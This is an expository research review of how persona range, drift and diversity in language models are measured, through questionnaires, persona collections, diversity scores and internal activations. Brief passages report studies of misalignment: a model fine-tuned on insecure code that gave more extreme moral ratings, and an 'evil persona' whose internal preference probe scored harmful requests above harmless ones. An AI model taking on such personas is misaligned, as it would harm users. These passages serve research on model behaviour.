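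Another weakness of line-to-line consistency is that it can rise while prompt-to-line consistency falls, as Abdulhai and colleagues found for Llama and Mistral in conversations of up to 300 lines. They suggest that lines which no longer fit the persona still fit one another. The rise is surprising because each new line has more earlier lines to contradict. If any two lines had a 1% chance of conflict, the thirtieth line would avoid conflict with all 29 earlier lines only about 75% of the time. The score may also have risen because the judge overlooked contradictions in long transcripts.

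The same caution applies to training a model for consistency. Abdulhai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. At 60 lines, the patient's score on that measure rose from 0.57 to 0.88. This is a large gain, but they don't report whether different patients remained distinct, and the model would also have earned the reward by giving templated replies.

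### Repeated questions over a hundred rounds

Repeating a questionnaire during a conversation shows where a persona drifts, but the questions can alter the conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) avoid this by asking the questions in copies of saved dialogues. They choose ten points in each dialogue and add each test question to a separate copy of the text up to that point.

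Researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of just over 100 rounds. Six of the models were open-weight, with 4 to 49 billion parameters, and the seventh was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user interviewed the character in half the dialogues and asked for recipes, travel plans and similar help in the other half.

At each point the models answered 44 open questions about the Big Five traits, and a judge model rated the answers. The ratings moved away from the characters' reference values and towards those of the same model with no persona. This happened more in the task dialogues, where the model had to help the user and play a character at once. After 102 rounds, Gemma-3-27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about drugs by describing itself as a safe and helpful AI assistant.

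Luz de Araujo and colleagues also looked for words and combinations of words that distinguished a character from the model without a persona, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful hunter Gaston. They found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full dialogue than with no dialogue (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%). Every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, so the character's description was still in the input. The study didn't measure whether the characters also became more like one another.

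Larger models lost less fidelity in this study. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, tested nine models and found that larger ones drifted more. They also found that assigning a persona may not help a model keep its identity. Their models talked to each other, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave every model the same user lines. When two models talk, drift in one can cause drift in the other, which may explain some of the disagreement between the studies.

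### Reminders and recent models

More capable models still drift. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The student and the friend took 14 turns each. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest segment on 18 symptoms, without seeing the persona description.

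Repeating the full description during the conversation reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. These interventions worked no better when triggered by drift in the ratings than when given on a fixed schedule. The most effective method, which reduced drift by 87%, used another model to compare the student's current symptoms with those in the first segment and write a specific correction. But this model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated, so the simulated student may have improved only on what the test measures. None of the methods eliminated drift. Leins and colleagues had no human students for comparison, and a real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation continues.

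Direct questions can miss this kind of drift. Leins and colleagues cite a study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues in which models kept describing themselves in line with the persona while it faded from their spontaneous behaviour. The Q&A score of Abdulhai and colleagues could have the same problem. The model is given the persona description again whenever it answers the questions, so a correct answer may show only that it can look up the persona.

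### Reporting the range that a model keeps

None of these scores gives the number of personas that remain distinct. Merrill and Srivastava come closest, by applying their speaker classifiers separately to the first and last tenth of each simulated meeting. When the models were given only a prompt, the share of lines attributed to the intended speaker fell from the first tenth to the last by 18 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The models' input included at most 1,024 tokens of the meeting so far, so an ever-longer history can't fully explain these drops.

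A fuller report would give the between-persona number at every turn. Researchers could save the conversations, cut them at the chosen turns and ask every persona the same questions, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did. Every persona should also receive the same user lines and have several separate conversations, because with only one, the effect of the persona couldn't be separated from the effect of its conversation history. The number of answers must be the same at every turn, since the score depends on sample size.

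In this invented example, twenty personas are distinct at turn 1, but only eight voices remain at turn 20. In one case, similar personas merge in pairs and threes. In the other, all the personas that lose their own voice merge into the assistant. Personas that share a voice give the same range of answers, and different voices have no answers in common. Each bar shows the between-persona number of order 1.

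| Turn | Distinct voices | Merging in small groups | Merging into the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | ████████████████████ 20.0 | ████████████████████ 20.0 |
| 5 | 17 | ████████████████ 16.2 | ███████████████ 15.2 |
| 10 | 13 | ████████████ 12.3 | █████████ 8.7 |
| 15 | 10 | ██████████ 10.0 | █████ 5.3 |
| 20 | 8 | ████████ 7.8 | ████ 3.8 |

Both cases end with eight voices, but the effective number is 7.8 in one and 3.8 in the other. In the second case, 13 of the 20 personas sound like the assistant, and the other seven still have their own voices. It therefore helps to report the number of distinct voices and the size of the largest group next to the curve.

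The curve also can't show whether the personas that remain distinct are still the assigned ones. If the sergeant and the musician swapped characters, the between-persona number would stay at 2. A classifier trained on answers from turn 1 and tested on answers from turn 20 would reveal the swap, because it would label the sergeant's answers as the musician's.

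## Do larger or more detailed persona collections reveal a wider range?

Researchers can find a persona only if they prompt the model with a description of it. A study that describes only five of the 20 personas a model can adopt will understate the model's range. A varied persona collection (a large set of written descriptions used as prompts) makes this less likely, but it doesn't guarantee varied output.

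Public collections now hold millions of persona descriptions, far more than most studies use. It is unclear whether more descriptions, or longer ones, lead a model to produce more distinct personas.

### How researchers built two large collections

In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe Persona Hub, a collection of personas they built to generate varied training data. They showed a language model a web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. Given a clinical guideline on injections for children, for example, the model described a pediatric nurse who keeps her patients safe and comfortable. Some people, such as beggars and small children, leave few traces on the web. To include them, Ge and colleagues asked the model who was close to each persona, and repeated this step six times. Asked about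 the nurse, the model described a child with a chronic illness.

They then removed near-duplicates, first by comparing words and then by comparing embeddings, with a similarity limit of 0.9. This left 1,015,863,523 descriptions, most of them one or two sentences long. The first public release contained 200,000.

The limit of 0.9 removes copies but would allow a very uniform collection. If every pair of descriptions had a similarity of 0.85, the filter would keep them all, yet their order-2 Vendi score would be only 1/0.85² ≈ 1.4, however many there were. The real collection is surely more varied than that, but we can't tell by how much from its size.

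NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas starts from population statistics. According to Meyer and Corneil's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, a statistical model fitted to census and similar data first draws a person's age, education, occupation, marital status and location, with realistic correlations between them. The pipeline also draws a score for each Big Five trait from a bell curve and converts it into a phrase such as "Generally reserved". A language model uses all this to write the person's background, skills, goals and hobbies. In a second step, a language model writes short descriptions of the same person as a worker, a patient, a traveller and so on.

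The published size of a collection can count descriptions rather than people. Hugging Face's *Nemotron-Personas* reports 600,000 personas for the first release, but these are six descriptions each of 100,000 people. For the enlarged American collection, Hugging Face's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) reports 6 million personas, whereas *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists 1 million. The larger figure probably also counts six descriptions per person.

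A language model wrote the descriptions in both collections, so some of the variety in the web pages or the census may have been lost before any other model read the descriptions.

### Similar descriptions and similar texts

Ge and colleagues tested whether different personas lead to different output. They sampled 100 pairs of personas at each of three levels of similarity (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and had a language model write one maths problem per persona at a temperature of zero. More similar personas tended to produce more similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the personas. Even for personas with a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75. They conclude that Persona Hub can ensure diverse data even at a scale of a billion.

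The test doesn't fully support this conclusion. It didn't compare two wordings of the same persona, which might also have led to different problems, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the person described. Comparing pairs is also weak evidence about repetition across a billion texts. Much of the variety is in the subject matter, since a removal driver gets a problem about a truck and a chemist gets one about a reaction. When the prompt required every problem to involve finance and probability, the problems became more alike.

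*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that requests written with Persona Hub descriptions were less diverse than requests written by people. One of its measures, the n-gram diversity score, is based on the share of distinct word sequences in a set of texts. The score was 2.00 for the requests released with Persona Hub and 1.51 for another set built from the same personas, compared with 2.33 and 2.44 for two human-written sets.

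### Coarse and detailed descriptions

Kambhatla and colleagues also tested whether the amount of detail in a persona description matters. They took 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 Persona Hub descriptions, then made a coarse version of each description by keeping only its first clause. For example, "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion parameters) answered the prompts with no persona, with coarse personas and with detailed ones.

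The table shows the n-gram diversity score and the compression ratio, which is the size of the texts divided by their compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a lower ratio means more diversity.

| Texts | Measure | No persona | Coarse | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Compression ratio | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | N-gram diversity | 2.87 | 2.85 | 2.84 |
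| DeepSeek-V3 | Compression ratio | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | N-gram diversity | 3.15 | 3.23 | 3.26 |

Personas made DeepSeek-V3's texts more diverse on both measures. For Llama, one measure improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas help mainly in larger models, although these two models differ in much more than size. The extra detail in the personas made almost no difference for either model. Telling the models to keep their answers as short as the human ones lowered the compression ratio about as much as personas did for DeepSeek-V3 (to 2.29) and more than personas did for Llama (to 2.57).

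The design makes persona effects hard to see. Each score covers 100 answers to 100 different prompts, so most of the variety comes from the prompts, with or without personas. Having all 100 personas answer the same prompt would be a more sensitive test.

### Five levels of detail

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, kept the question fixed and varied the detail. Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions that real users had asked, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and AI ethics. Yao described the same 20 people at four levels of detail:

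- *Role* gives only an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher".
- *Basic* adds name, age, race, gender and location.
- *Mid* adds education, income, marital status, religion and politics, for a total of about 60 words.
- *Pro* adds a life story of about 150 words.

A fifth condition, *None*, had no persona. Yao used another language model to extract the separate opinions from each answer, then embedded the opinions and averaged the distance over all pairs. The effect size is (n⁺ − n⁻)/n, where n⁺ is the number of questions on which one condition had the greater average distance, n⁻ is the number on which the other did, and n is 100.

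Going from None to Role had an effect of at least 0.62 on every model, which means that opinions were more spread out on at least 81 of the 100 questions if there were no ties. On most models, this step produced more than half of the total gain from None to Pro, which averaged 13.6%. Going from Role to Basic brought no consistent gain, and on three models it reduced the spread, with effects between 0.60 and 0.72. Going from Basic to Mid changed the average distance by only 0.004. Adding the life story then increased the spread slightly on all seven models.

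Yao also had people compare 42 pairs of Role and Basic answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Role answer broader 38% of the time and the Basic answer broader 29% of the time, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

A one-sentence occupation raised the average distance about 2.5 times as much as the best of four simpler methods, which included a higher temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. This result is useful to anyone who wants varied answers with little effort, but it is weaker evidence about whether models use detail.

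Suppose nurses' views on night shifts are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and a perfect simulator receives the prompt "You are a nurse" five times. It plays five different nurses, who might answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If it instead receives detailed descriptions of those same five nurses, the answers are again 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The added detail turns within-persona diversity into between-persona diversity and leaves the diversity of the pooled answers unchanged. If we sampled each description many times, the between-persona number would be 1 for the short prompt and 5 for the detailed ones.

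Pooled scores like those of Kambhatla and Yao therefore can't distinguish a model that uses the details well from one that ignores them, but repeated answers from each description could. On three models, answers varied less with Basic than with Role, which is harder to reconcile with good simulation. Yao suggests that demographic labels may call up stereotypes, which would make the answers more alike.

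Detail may also help with persona fidelity instead of variety. *DeepPersona* (2025) reports that simulated citizens with deeper profiles came 17% closer to real Big Five data than ordinary simulated citizens did. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues in its subtitle that more detailed and realistic profiles are all one needs. (Some measurements of internal activations, on the other hand, show a model's hidden states contracting as descriptions get richer.)

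### More people instead of more detail

Yao concludes that adding personas has more effect than enriching the existing ones, even though going from 5 to 20 personas barely increased the average distance between opinions. Average distance needn't increase when new personas fill gaps between existing ones. For example, five people evenly spaced from 1 to 5 on a line are 2.0 apart on average, while twenty people evenly spaced over the same range are only 1.5 apart, although they represent more positions.

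Evidence that adding people widens the range of opinions comes from a different measure. Yao divided the 20 personas at random into four groups and sorted their opinions into clusters of similar ones. Between 59% and 82% of the clusters in one group had no close match in another, so each group contributed many opinions that the others lacked.

Some of these differences are due to chance. When Yao randomly split the answers generated without personas into two halves, about 30% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other. This baseline is probably too low for groups of five personas. Each half contained about 170 opinions per question, while five personas at the most detailed level give about 50, and smaller samples miss more clusters by chance. Comparing two separate runs of the same five personas would give a fairer baseline. Adding more personas plausibly widens the range of opinions,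 but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Covering what is possible or matching what is common

Adding personas at random is a slow way to reach rare combinations of traits. In the Nemotron-Personas pipeline, a trait is "very high" if it is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is true of about 7% of people. If traits are independent, about one person in 224 is very high in both openness and neuroticism, and a random sample of 25 personas has only an 11% chance of including one.

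Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A simulated opinion poll should contain each kind of person in the right proportion. A company testing a product for dangerous failures also needs the rare users, even if they are overrepresented. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) calls the first aim density matching and the second support coverage. Support coverage is closer to persona range, because whether a model can play an open, anxious person doesn't depend on how many such people there are.

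Their method produces a program that writes personas for a given situation, such as customers of food delivery apps in London. The program receives two or three dimensions on which people might differ, such as budget and dietary preferences. It has a language model first decide where each person stands on these dimensions, then expand each position into a full description. The open-weight model Gemma-3-27B writes the descriptions and answers a questionnaire as each persona. Averaging a persona's answers on each dimension gives its position in a space of two or three dimensions.

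Six measures describe how well 25 such points fill the space. The table gives scores on ten questionnaires not used to develop the program. Paglieri and colleagues' main results leave out the smallest distance.

| Measure | Better if | Evolved program | Nemotron-Personas | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of the space with a persona nearby | Higher | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Volume of the smallest convex shape around all the points | Higher | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
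| Average distance between two personas | Higher | 2.72 | 2.56 | 0.92 |
| Smallest distance between two personas | Higher | – | – | – |
| Radius of the largest empty region | Lower | 2.68 | 2.76 | 3.61 |
| Divergence from an even spread | Lower | 10.1 | 15.1 | 24.7 |

Coverage here refers to the space of possible answers, not to a sample of real people. Using several measures makes sense because each has a weakness. Personas placed only at the corners of the space would have the largest possible volume but leave the centre empty. A tight grid of personas in the centre would contain no duplicates, even though its volume would be small.

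Paglieri and colleagues found the program through an evolutionary search that began with three hand-written versions. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeatedly rewrote the code, and the search kept the versions that scored best on any of the six measures. The search ran for 500 rounds and took about 25 million calls to Gemma. When the researchers simply asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the starting program for diversity, the result had coverage of only 0.65.

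A large persona collection has an advantage over a small one only if researchers use much of it or choose from it deliberately. For their comparison with Nemotron-Personas, Paglieri and colleagues drew 25 of its 100,000 descriptions at random. A collection of 1,000 with the same mix of people would have given about the same score.

Unlike the Nemotron descriptions, the evolved program's descriptions could also draw on the questionnaire's dimensions. For example, the program could describe a person as short of money before Gemma answered questions about budgets as that person. High coverage therefore mainly shows that Gemma follows explicit instructions on two or three dimensions.

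### Scores that combine the prompts and the model

Because Gemma both wrote the personas and played them, its coverage score of 0.82 measures the prompts and the model together. Paglieri and colleagues ran the same code with two other models. Coverage was lower for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.75) and Qwen 3.5 27B (0.81), but both had larger volumes than Gemma (0.47 and 0.61, compared with 0.36), so the models' ranking depends on the measure. Even if the measures agreed, we couldn't tell which model plays personas best, because each model presumably wrote its own descriptions. That comparison would require giving every model the same descriptions.

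Paglieri and colleagues also tested the effect of the descriptions alone. They had Gemma play 100 personas from each source and compared the personas' Big Five answers with those of 1,000 people. Personas from the evolved program covered 62.9% of the human distribution, and those from Nemotron-Personas covered 51.5%. These figures aren't comparable with the coverage scores of Xiao and colleagues, which used a different method and sample size. Nearly all the evolved personas (98%) stayed within the range of real answers, so the program didn't gain coverage by producing impossible people like those MiniMax-M2-Her seemed to play.

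This result is surprising at first, because the Nemotron pipeline draws personality traits from a bell curve and the evolved program isn't designed to match human statistics. The spread must have shrunk between the sampled traits and the final answers. Either the language models that wrote the Nemotron descriptions toned down the traits or Gemma did when it played the people described, but the test can't show which.

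Paglieri and colleagues also had the personas react to a car crash caused by a distracted driver. Personas from the other sources stayed polite and cooperative, but some of the evolved ones lost their temper. This suggests that the gain in diversity extends beyond rating scales, though the researchers caution that diversity in free text is hard to measure.

### Choosing a set of five

*Breaking Homogeneity* tests deliberately chosen sets of only five personas. One method selects the five that best represent a pool drawn from Persona Hub. Another selects the five whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. A third uses a language model to add new, unusual personas to the pool, then selects five by the same rule.

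Choosing a set of people to represent the pool conflicts with choosing one that is as spread out as possible. In one comparison, 90% of the pool was within a given distance of someone in the representative set, but only 0.5% was that close to someone in the most spread-out set, which consists of outliers with hardly anyone nearby.

To see whether spread in the descriptions carries over to the answers, the paper uses a separation score:

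separation = average distance between answers by different personas − average distance between answers by the same persona

Gemma-4-31B gave 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended questions. Separation was 0.068 for five random personas and 0.126 for the newly written ones. These numbers are hard to interpret alone, but the paper also gives the average similarity of all the answers, which was 0.864 and 0.798. If each persona gave ten answers and both scores use cosine distance, we can work out the two averages:

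| Set of five | Same persona | Different personas | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.068 |
| Newly written | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.126 |

Almost all the gain therefore comes from differences between personas. With these averages, the order-2 formula gives a between-persona number of roughly 1.1 for the random set and 1.3 for the new one, out of a possible 5. An embedding gives answers to the same question a high similarity, so these values can be low even if the personas sound different.

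Persona sets with more spread-out descriptions tended to produce more spread-out answers, but the relationship was loose. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, the correlation was 0.55 on these questions and 0.40 on a task about unusual uses for everyday objects. The second correlation has a 90% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.78, so it could be zero. The matched comparisons are more convincing, because the spread-out set produced more varied answers than the representative set in all 12.

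### A lower bound on the range

The number of personas that remain distinguishable after corrections for chance and copied wording is a lower bound on the model's persona range under the prompts tried. If a collection produces only eight such personas, the model may still be able to play others that nobody has described well enough.

Coverage levelled off as Xiao and colleagues added personas. They built all of them from the same 26 attributes, so the plateau shows the limit of that method with a given model. Gemma's coverage of human personalities rose from 51.5% to 62.9% when the descriptions came from a different source and the model stayed the same, so another way of building personas might also have raised the plateau.

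The rest of the prompt also affects how far apart the personas appear. When *Breaking Homogeneity* combined the newly written personas with a method that makes the model reason in several ways before answering, separation fell from 0.126 to 0.021, even though the personas and the model were the same. A study that used only the combined prompt would have reported that the personas hardly differed.

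## Can the range be read from a model's internal activations?

The measures described so far are based on personas' texts or ratings. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the computation behind an answer. Each layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model represents a sergeant and a musician differently, its activations should differ between the two personas.

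### From answers to a role vector

Researchers turn a persona into a vector by having the model answer many questions in that role, recording one layer's activations at every token of the answers, and averaging them. Because every persona answers the same questions, averaging should cancel much of what is specific to each question.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, averaging (100, 1, 2) for the retired sergeant, (100, 5, 2) for the street musician and (100, 3, 3) for the night-shift nurse. The sergeant's and musician's averages are 4 apart, and the nurse's is about 2.2 from each.

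Principal component analysis describes the whole set of personas. It subtracts their mean vector, here (100, 3, 2.33), and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The first activation contributes nothing because it is the same for every persona. The first component lies along the second activation and accounts for 92% of the variance, and the second component lies along the third activation and accounts for the other 8%.

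### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied this method to 275 roles, from engineer and gamer to ghost and hive. They combined five prompts for each role with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model graded each answer as fully role-playing, somewhat role-playing (the model still calls itself an AI but shows some of the role's attributes) or not role-playing. The researchers discarded the third group and made a separate vector from each of the other two if it had at least ten answers, so the vectors describe only successful role-play. A role could be included with just ten successful answers out of 1,200, so its inclusion doesn't mean that the model adopts it reliably.

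| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

The first component was much the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were towards one end, and bohemian, bard and ghost were towards the other. Lu and colleagues also had each model answer as its default assistant. Each component can be put on a scale from 0 to 1 between its most extreme roles. On that scale, the default was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other leading components. The researchers concluded that the first component measures how much a role resembles the Assistant.

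The method may have contributed to this result, because many roles have two vectors, one from answers in which the model still calls itself an AI and one from answers in which it doesn't. This adds a difference in Assistant-likeness to the data. But Lu and colleagues found a similar first component, running from conscientious, calm traits to impulsive ones, when they repeated the analysis without that split, using 240 traits instead of roles.

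### Why dimensions are not a number of personas

A few components can distinguish many personas, so Gemma's four and Llama's 19 are not counts of personas. In the small example, the sergeant, the nurse and the musician lie at −2, 0 and 2 on the first component, so one component separates three personas. If we could tell five positions apart on each of four components, we could distinguish 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Fictional characters show the same pattern. In *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026), six dimensions account for 74.6% of the variance in trait ratings of 2,000 characters from film and television.

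A high number of dimensions doesn't guarantee many personas either, as MiniMax-M2-Her's erratic questionnaire answers showed.

The 70% threshold is also a convention. The remaining 30% of the variance may include what distinguishes a ghost from a wraith, or a retired sergeant from a retired army cook. The participation ratio avoids a threshold:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i. The measure is the order-2 effective number from the discussion of Vendi scores, applied to components. It is 1.17 for the three personas in the example. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports a similar result with a related measure, effective rank, which was well below eight for the vectors of eight personas.

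Costa and Vicente found that the differences between personas can grow even as the number of dimensions falls. They fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on insecure code, gave it 1,000 persona descriptions and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. The participation ratio was lower than in the original model or in a control fine-tuned on secure code, most clearly in the final layers. Yet on a moral questionnaire, the spread between the personas' mean answers rose by 37% to 112% across the four model families they tested, including this one, because the fine-tuned models gave more extreme ratings. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) makes the same distinction for survey answers. Simulated respondents can vary more than people on each question and still be low-dimensional if the same few patterns govern all their answers.

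The components also depend on which personas the researchers include. For example, *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) includes a refusing persona, a frustrated one and one that writes in emoji. Its first component runs from refusal to frustration, and its third separates emoji from capital letters.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest that personas are stable regions in the space that the components define. On this view, we would count personas by counting regions, and the number of components would only be the number of coordinates needed to locate them. They also reserve the word "persona" for a profile that is stable and recognisable when it recurs, which might exclude many characters that a model can play for a few lines.

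### Movement during a conversation

Researchers can use activations to track changes in a model's character at every turn, without a questionnaire. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's vector minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas and measured where each reply fell along the axis. The models had no assigned persona, and other language models played the users. Replies stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

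The position depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. An embedding of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Bounded tasks and technical questions kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away.

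Some of this movement may reflect subject matter. Lu and colleagues also analysed 18,777 assistant replies from a chat dataset, where the model was presumably playing its default character most of the time. The persona components still explained 19% to 34% of the variance in the activations, so these directions must reflect more than a change of character. Steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes, gives better evidence that the axis at least partly represents character. Models became more willing to identify as someone else when Lu and colleagues steered them away from the Assistant end.

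The study doesn't show whether assigned personas become more alike as a conversation continues. Researchers would have to track the distances between many role vectors from turn to turn to find out.

### A base model that reads and a base model that writes

Gemma 2 27B has both base and instruction-tuned versions, so Lu and colleagues could test whether the persona components exist before post-training. They fed the tuned model's answers to the base model, recorded the base model's activations and repeated the analysis. The first three pairs of corresponding components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Lu and colleagues call the components nearly identical and infer that the base model probably already had these axes.

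The two models' components have a lot in common, but "nearly identical" is a little strong. A cosine of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of 34°, whereas two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would be almost at right angles. Of the ten most extreme roles on each component, only three were the same in both models.

Lu and colleagues also report that the two models' vectors for the same role had a cosine similarity above 0.99. If they calculated this before subtracting the mean, the high value could come largely from what the vectors for all roles have in common. In the small example, the sergeant and the musician have a cosine similarity of 0.999 because both vectors contain the same large first number. We can't tell how much of the 0.99 is due to the role without knowing the similarity between different roles.

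The main limitation is that the base model only read the answers. Someone may recognise a Yorkshire accent without being able to imitate it. The result shows that the base model represents differences between characters in text it reads, but not that it would produce those characters from a description or maintain them.

In a further experiment that used the base models' own writing, Lu and colleagues steered base versions of Gemma and Llama along the axis and had them continue openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, both models more often wrote as helpful people such as therapists and consultants. The direction therefore affects which character a base model writes, but the experiment tested one axis, not the hundreds of roles in the original study.

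### Do richer descriptions bring personas closer together?

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between persona vectors. They started with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style (such as analytical or risk-seeking) and background. Each persona answered 72 questions, mostly about advertising, websites and its own life. They averaged the final-layer activations over all of a persona's answers to get its vector, then calculated the mean distance between personas.

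| Model | Age and gender | + education | + decision style | + background | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 29% |
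| Llama-3.2-90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 | 55% |

They call this contraction persona manifold collapse. (For the post-trained Qwen-72B, a figure caption in the same paper gives 9.79 at the fourth level and 5.41 at a fifth level that the table of results doesn't include. The direction is the same, but the endpoint is uncertain.)

Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the contraction to interference between attributes inside the model. Their controls rule out the simplest alternative, that long prompts blur the persona. When they described the same attributes in 12 to 2,050 tokens, the distances in Qwen-72B did not decline steadily with length. Three paraphrases of the same descriptions also gave almost equal distances, between 16.3 and 16.8. Format did affect the distance, which was 9.9 for a 12-token table and 14.6 for a 15-token description of the same attributes.

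The distances could also shrink because each attribute has less effect on the persona vector as more are added. Suppose each attribute contributes independently and equally to the vector, which is the average of these contributions. Spread then falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of attributes, just as the average of several dice varies less than a single die. Going from two attributes to five would reduce the distances by 37%, more than the reduction in any of the base models. Going from three to five would reduce them by 23%, compared with reductions of 18% to 22% in the post-trained models.

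Dilution doesn't explain the size of the first drop, though. It should have reduced the distances by 18% when education was added, but they fell by 44% to 47% in the post-trained models. This one addition accounted for about four-fifths of the total drop.

The wording of the descriptions may explain this. Every persona with a given attribute value gets the same paragraph for it, word for word. The printed paragraphs for a bachelor's degree, a master's degree and a PhD all describe someone who thinks analytically. If the paragraphs for other levels of education are similar, adding education gives personas of every age and gender the same trait, and their vectors should move closer together. The length and paraphrase controls don't test this, because they keep the attributes fixed. A better control would add the same paragraph to every persona, or write each richer persona's description from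 scratch.

Shared paragraphs can't fully explain why the personas were close together. Personas from Persona Hub and Nemotron-Personas weren't assembled from those paragraphs, yet they were also closer together than the age-and-gender personas. In the 72-billion-parameter model, the mean distance was 6.8 for Persona Hub, 5.2 for Nemotron-Personas and 14.4 for the age-and-gender personas. Excessive detail is also an unlikely explanation for the Persona Hub result, because its descriptions are short.

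Another possible explanation is the noise that remains after averaging the answers. A model told only that it is a woman aged 25 to 34 has to invent everything else, and it may invent different people in different answers. Suppose two personas have the same true average, and a typical answer lies 40 units from it. The average of 72 answers is then off by about 40/√72 = 4.7, so the two measured averages are about 6.7 apart by chance. If a richer description halves the scatter to 20, that distance falls to 3.3, even though the true averages haven't changed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't report the distance between two runs of the same persona, which would show how much of the 14.38 is noise. Keeping the vectors of individual answers would also make it possible to compare variation within and between personas.

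The table gives only limited support to the paper's conclusion that post-training amplifies the collapse. Distances fall by a larger percentage in the post-trained models because those models start with larger distances. With the richest descriptions, the two versions of Qwen-72B have almost the same distance (5.90 and 5.97), and the other two post-trained models have slightly larger distances than their base versions. This comparison is also uncertain, because post-training can change the overall size of the activations and therefore the distances.

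It is also unclear whether the contraction appears in behaviour. Bhattacharyya and colleagues selected pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in human surveys and tested whether the models separated the same pairs most. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. This is evidence of poor fidelity, although selecting only pairs with strong disagreement leaves less variation to correlate. Their test didn't compare short descriptions with rich ones, but Yao made that comparison and found no contraction of opinions when a life story was added.

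### Do personas share one internal structure?

If each persona had its own mechanism inside the model, researchers might be able to count personas by counting mechanisms. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas have separate mechanisms for preferences. They offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose, and calculated a score for how much it preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict these scores. For the default assistant, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the measured preferences on new tasks.

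Gilg and colleagues then applied the assistant's probe to other personas. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with an evil persona's preferences, even though those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. In a separate test, the probe scored harmful requests 4.52 points below matched harmless ones when the model was the assistant, and 1.15 points above them when it was the evil persona. The researchers also trained a probe on each of seven personas and tested it on the other six. In every pairing, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict.

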